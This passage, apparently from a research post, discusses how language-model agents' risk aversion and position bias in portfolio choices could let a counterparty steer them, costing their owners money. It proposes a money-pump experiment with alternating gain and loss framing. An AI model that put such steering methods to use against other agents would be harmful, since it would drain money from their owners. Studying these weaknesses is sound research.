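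Near indifference doesn't limit the owner's losses from steering in the same way, because the owner's preferences may differ from the agent's. With the risk aversion fitted to GPT-4o, a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation is worth about as much as one with a 12% return and a 31% standard deviation. A counterparty could easily steer GPT-4o towards the first. Even without a cycle, an owner who cared only about returns would then lose an average of seven percentage points a year, far more than most of the break-even fees.

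When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the position effect grew, and it grew proportionally more than the models' sensitivity to return and risk, which also increased. But after Llama 3.1 8B was finetuned toward near risk neutrality, it chose the first option 49.9% of the time, and its position effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### The missing experiment

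No published experiment seems to have charged a language model for repeated trades between the same options while changing the options' descriptions. Studies have tested parts of the argument separately, usually one choice at a time.

A direct test would give an agent an account and one of the two options, then repeatedly offer to swap its option for the other for a fee, alternating between gain and loss wording. It would need a control group with the same fees and constant wording, because an agent that chooses at random will also sometimes pay to switch and then pay to switch back. The effect of reframing would be only the additional fees paid under alternating wording. Varying the fee would show how much the agent will pay for each switch, and running the trades both in one conversation and in separate ones would show whether remembering earlier trades protects the agent from these losses.
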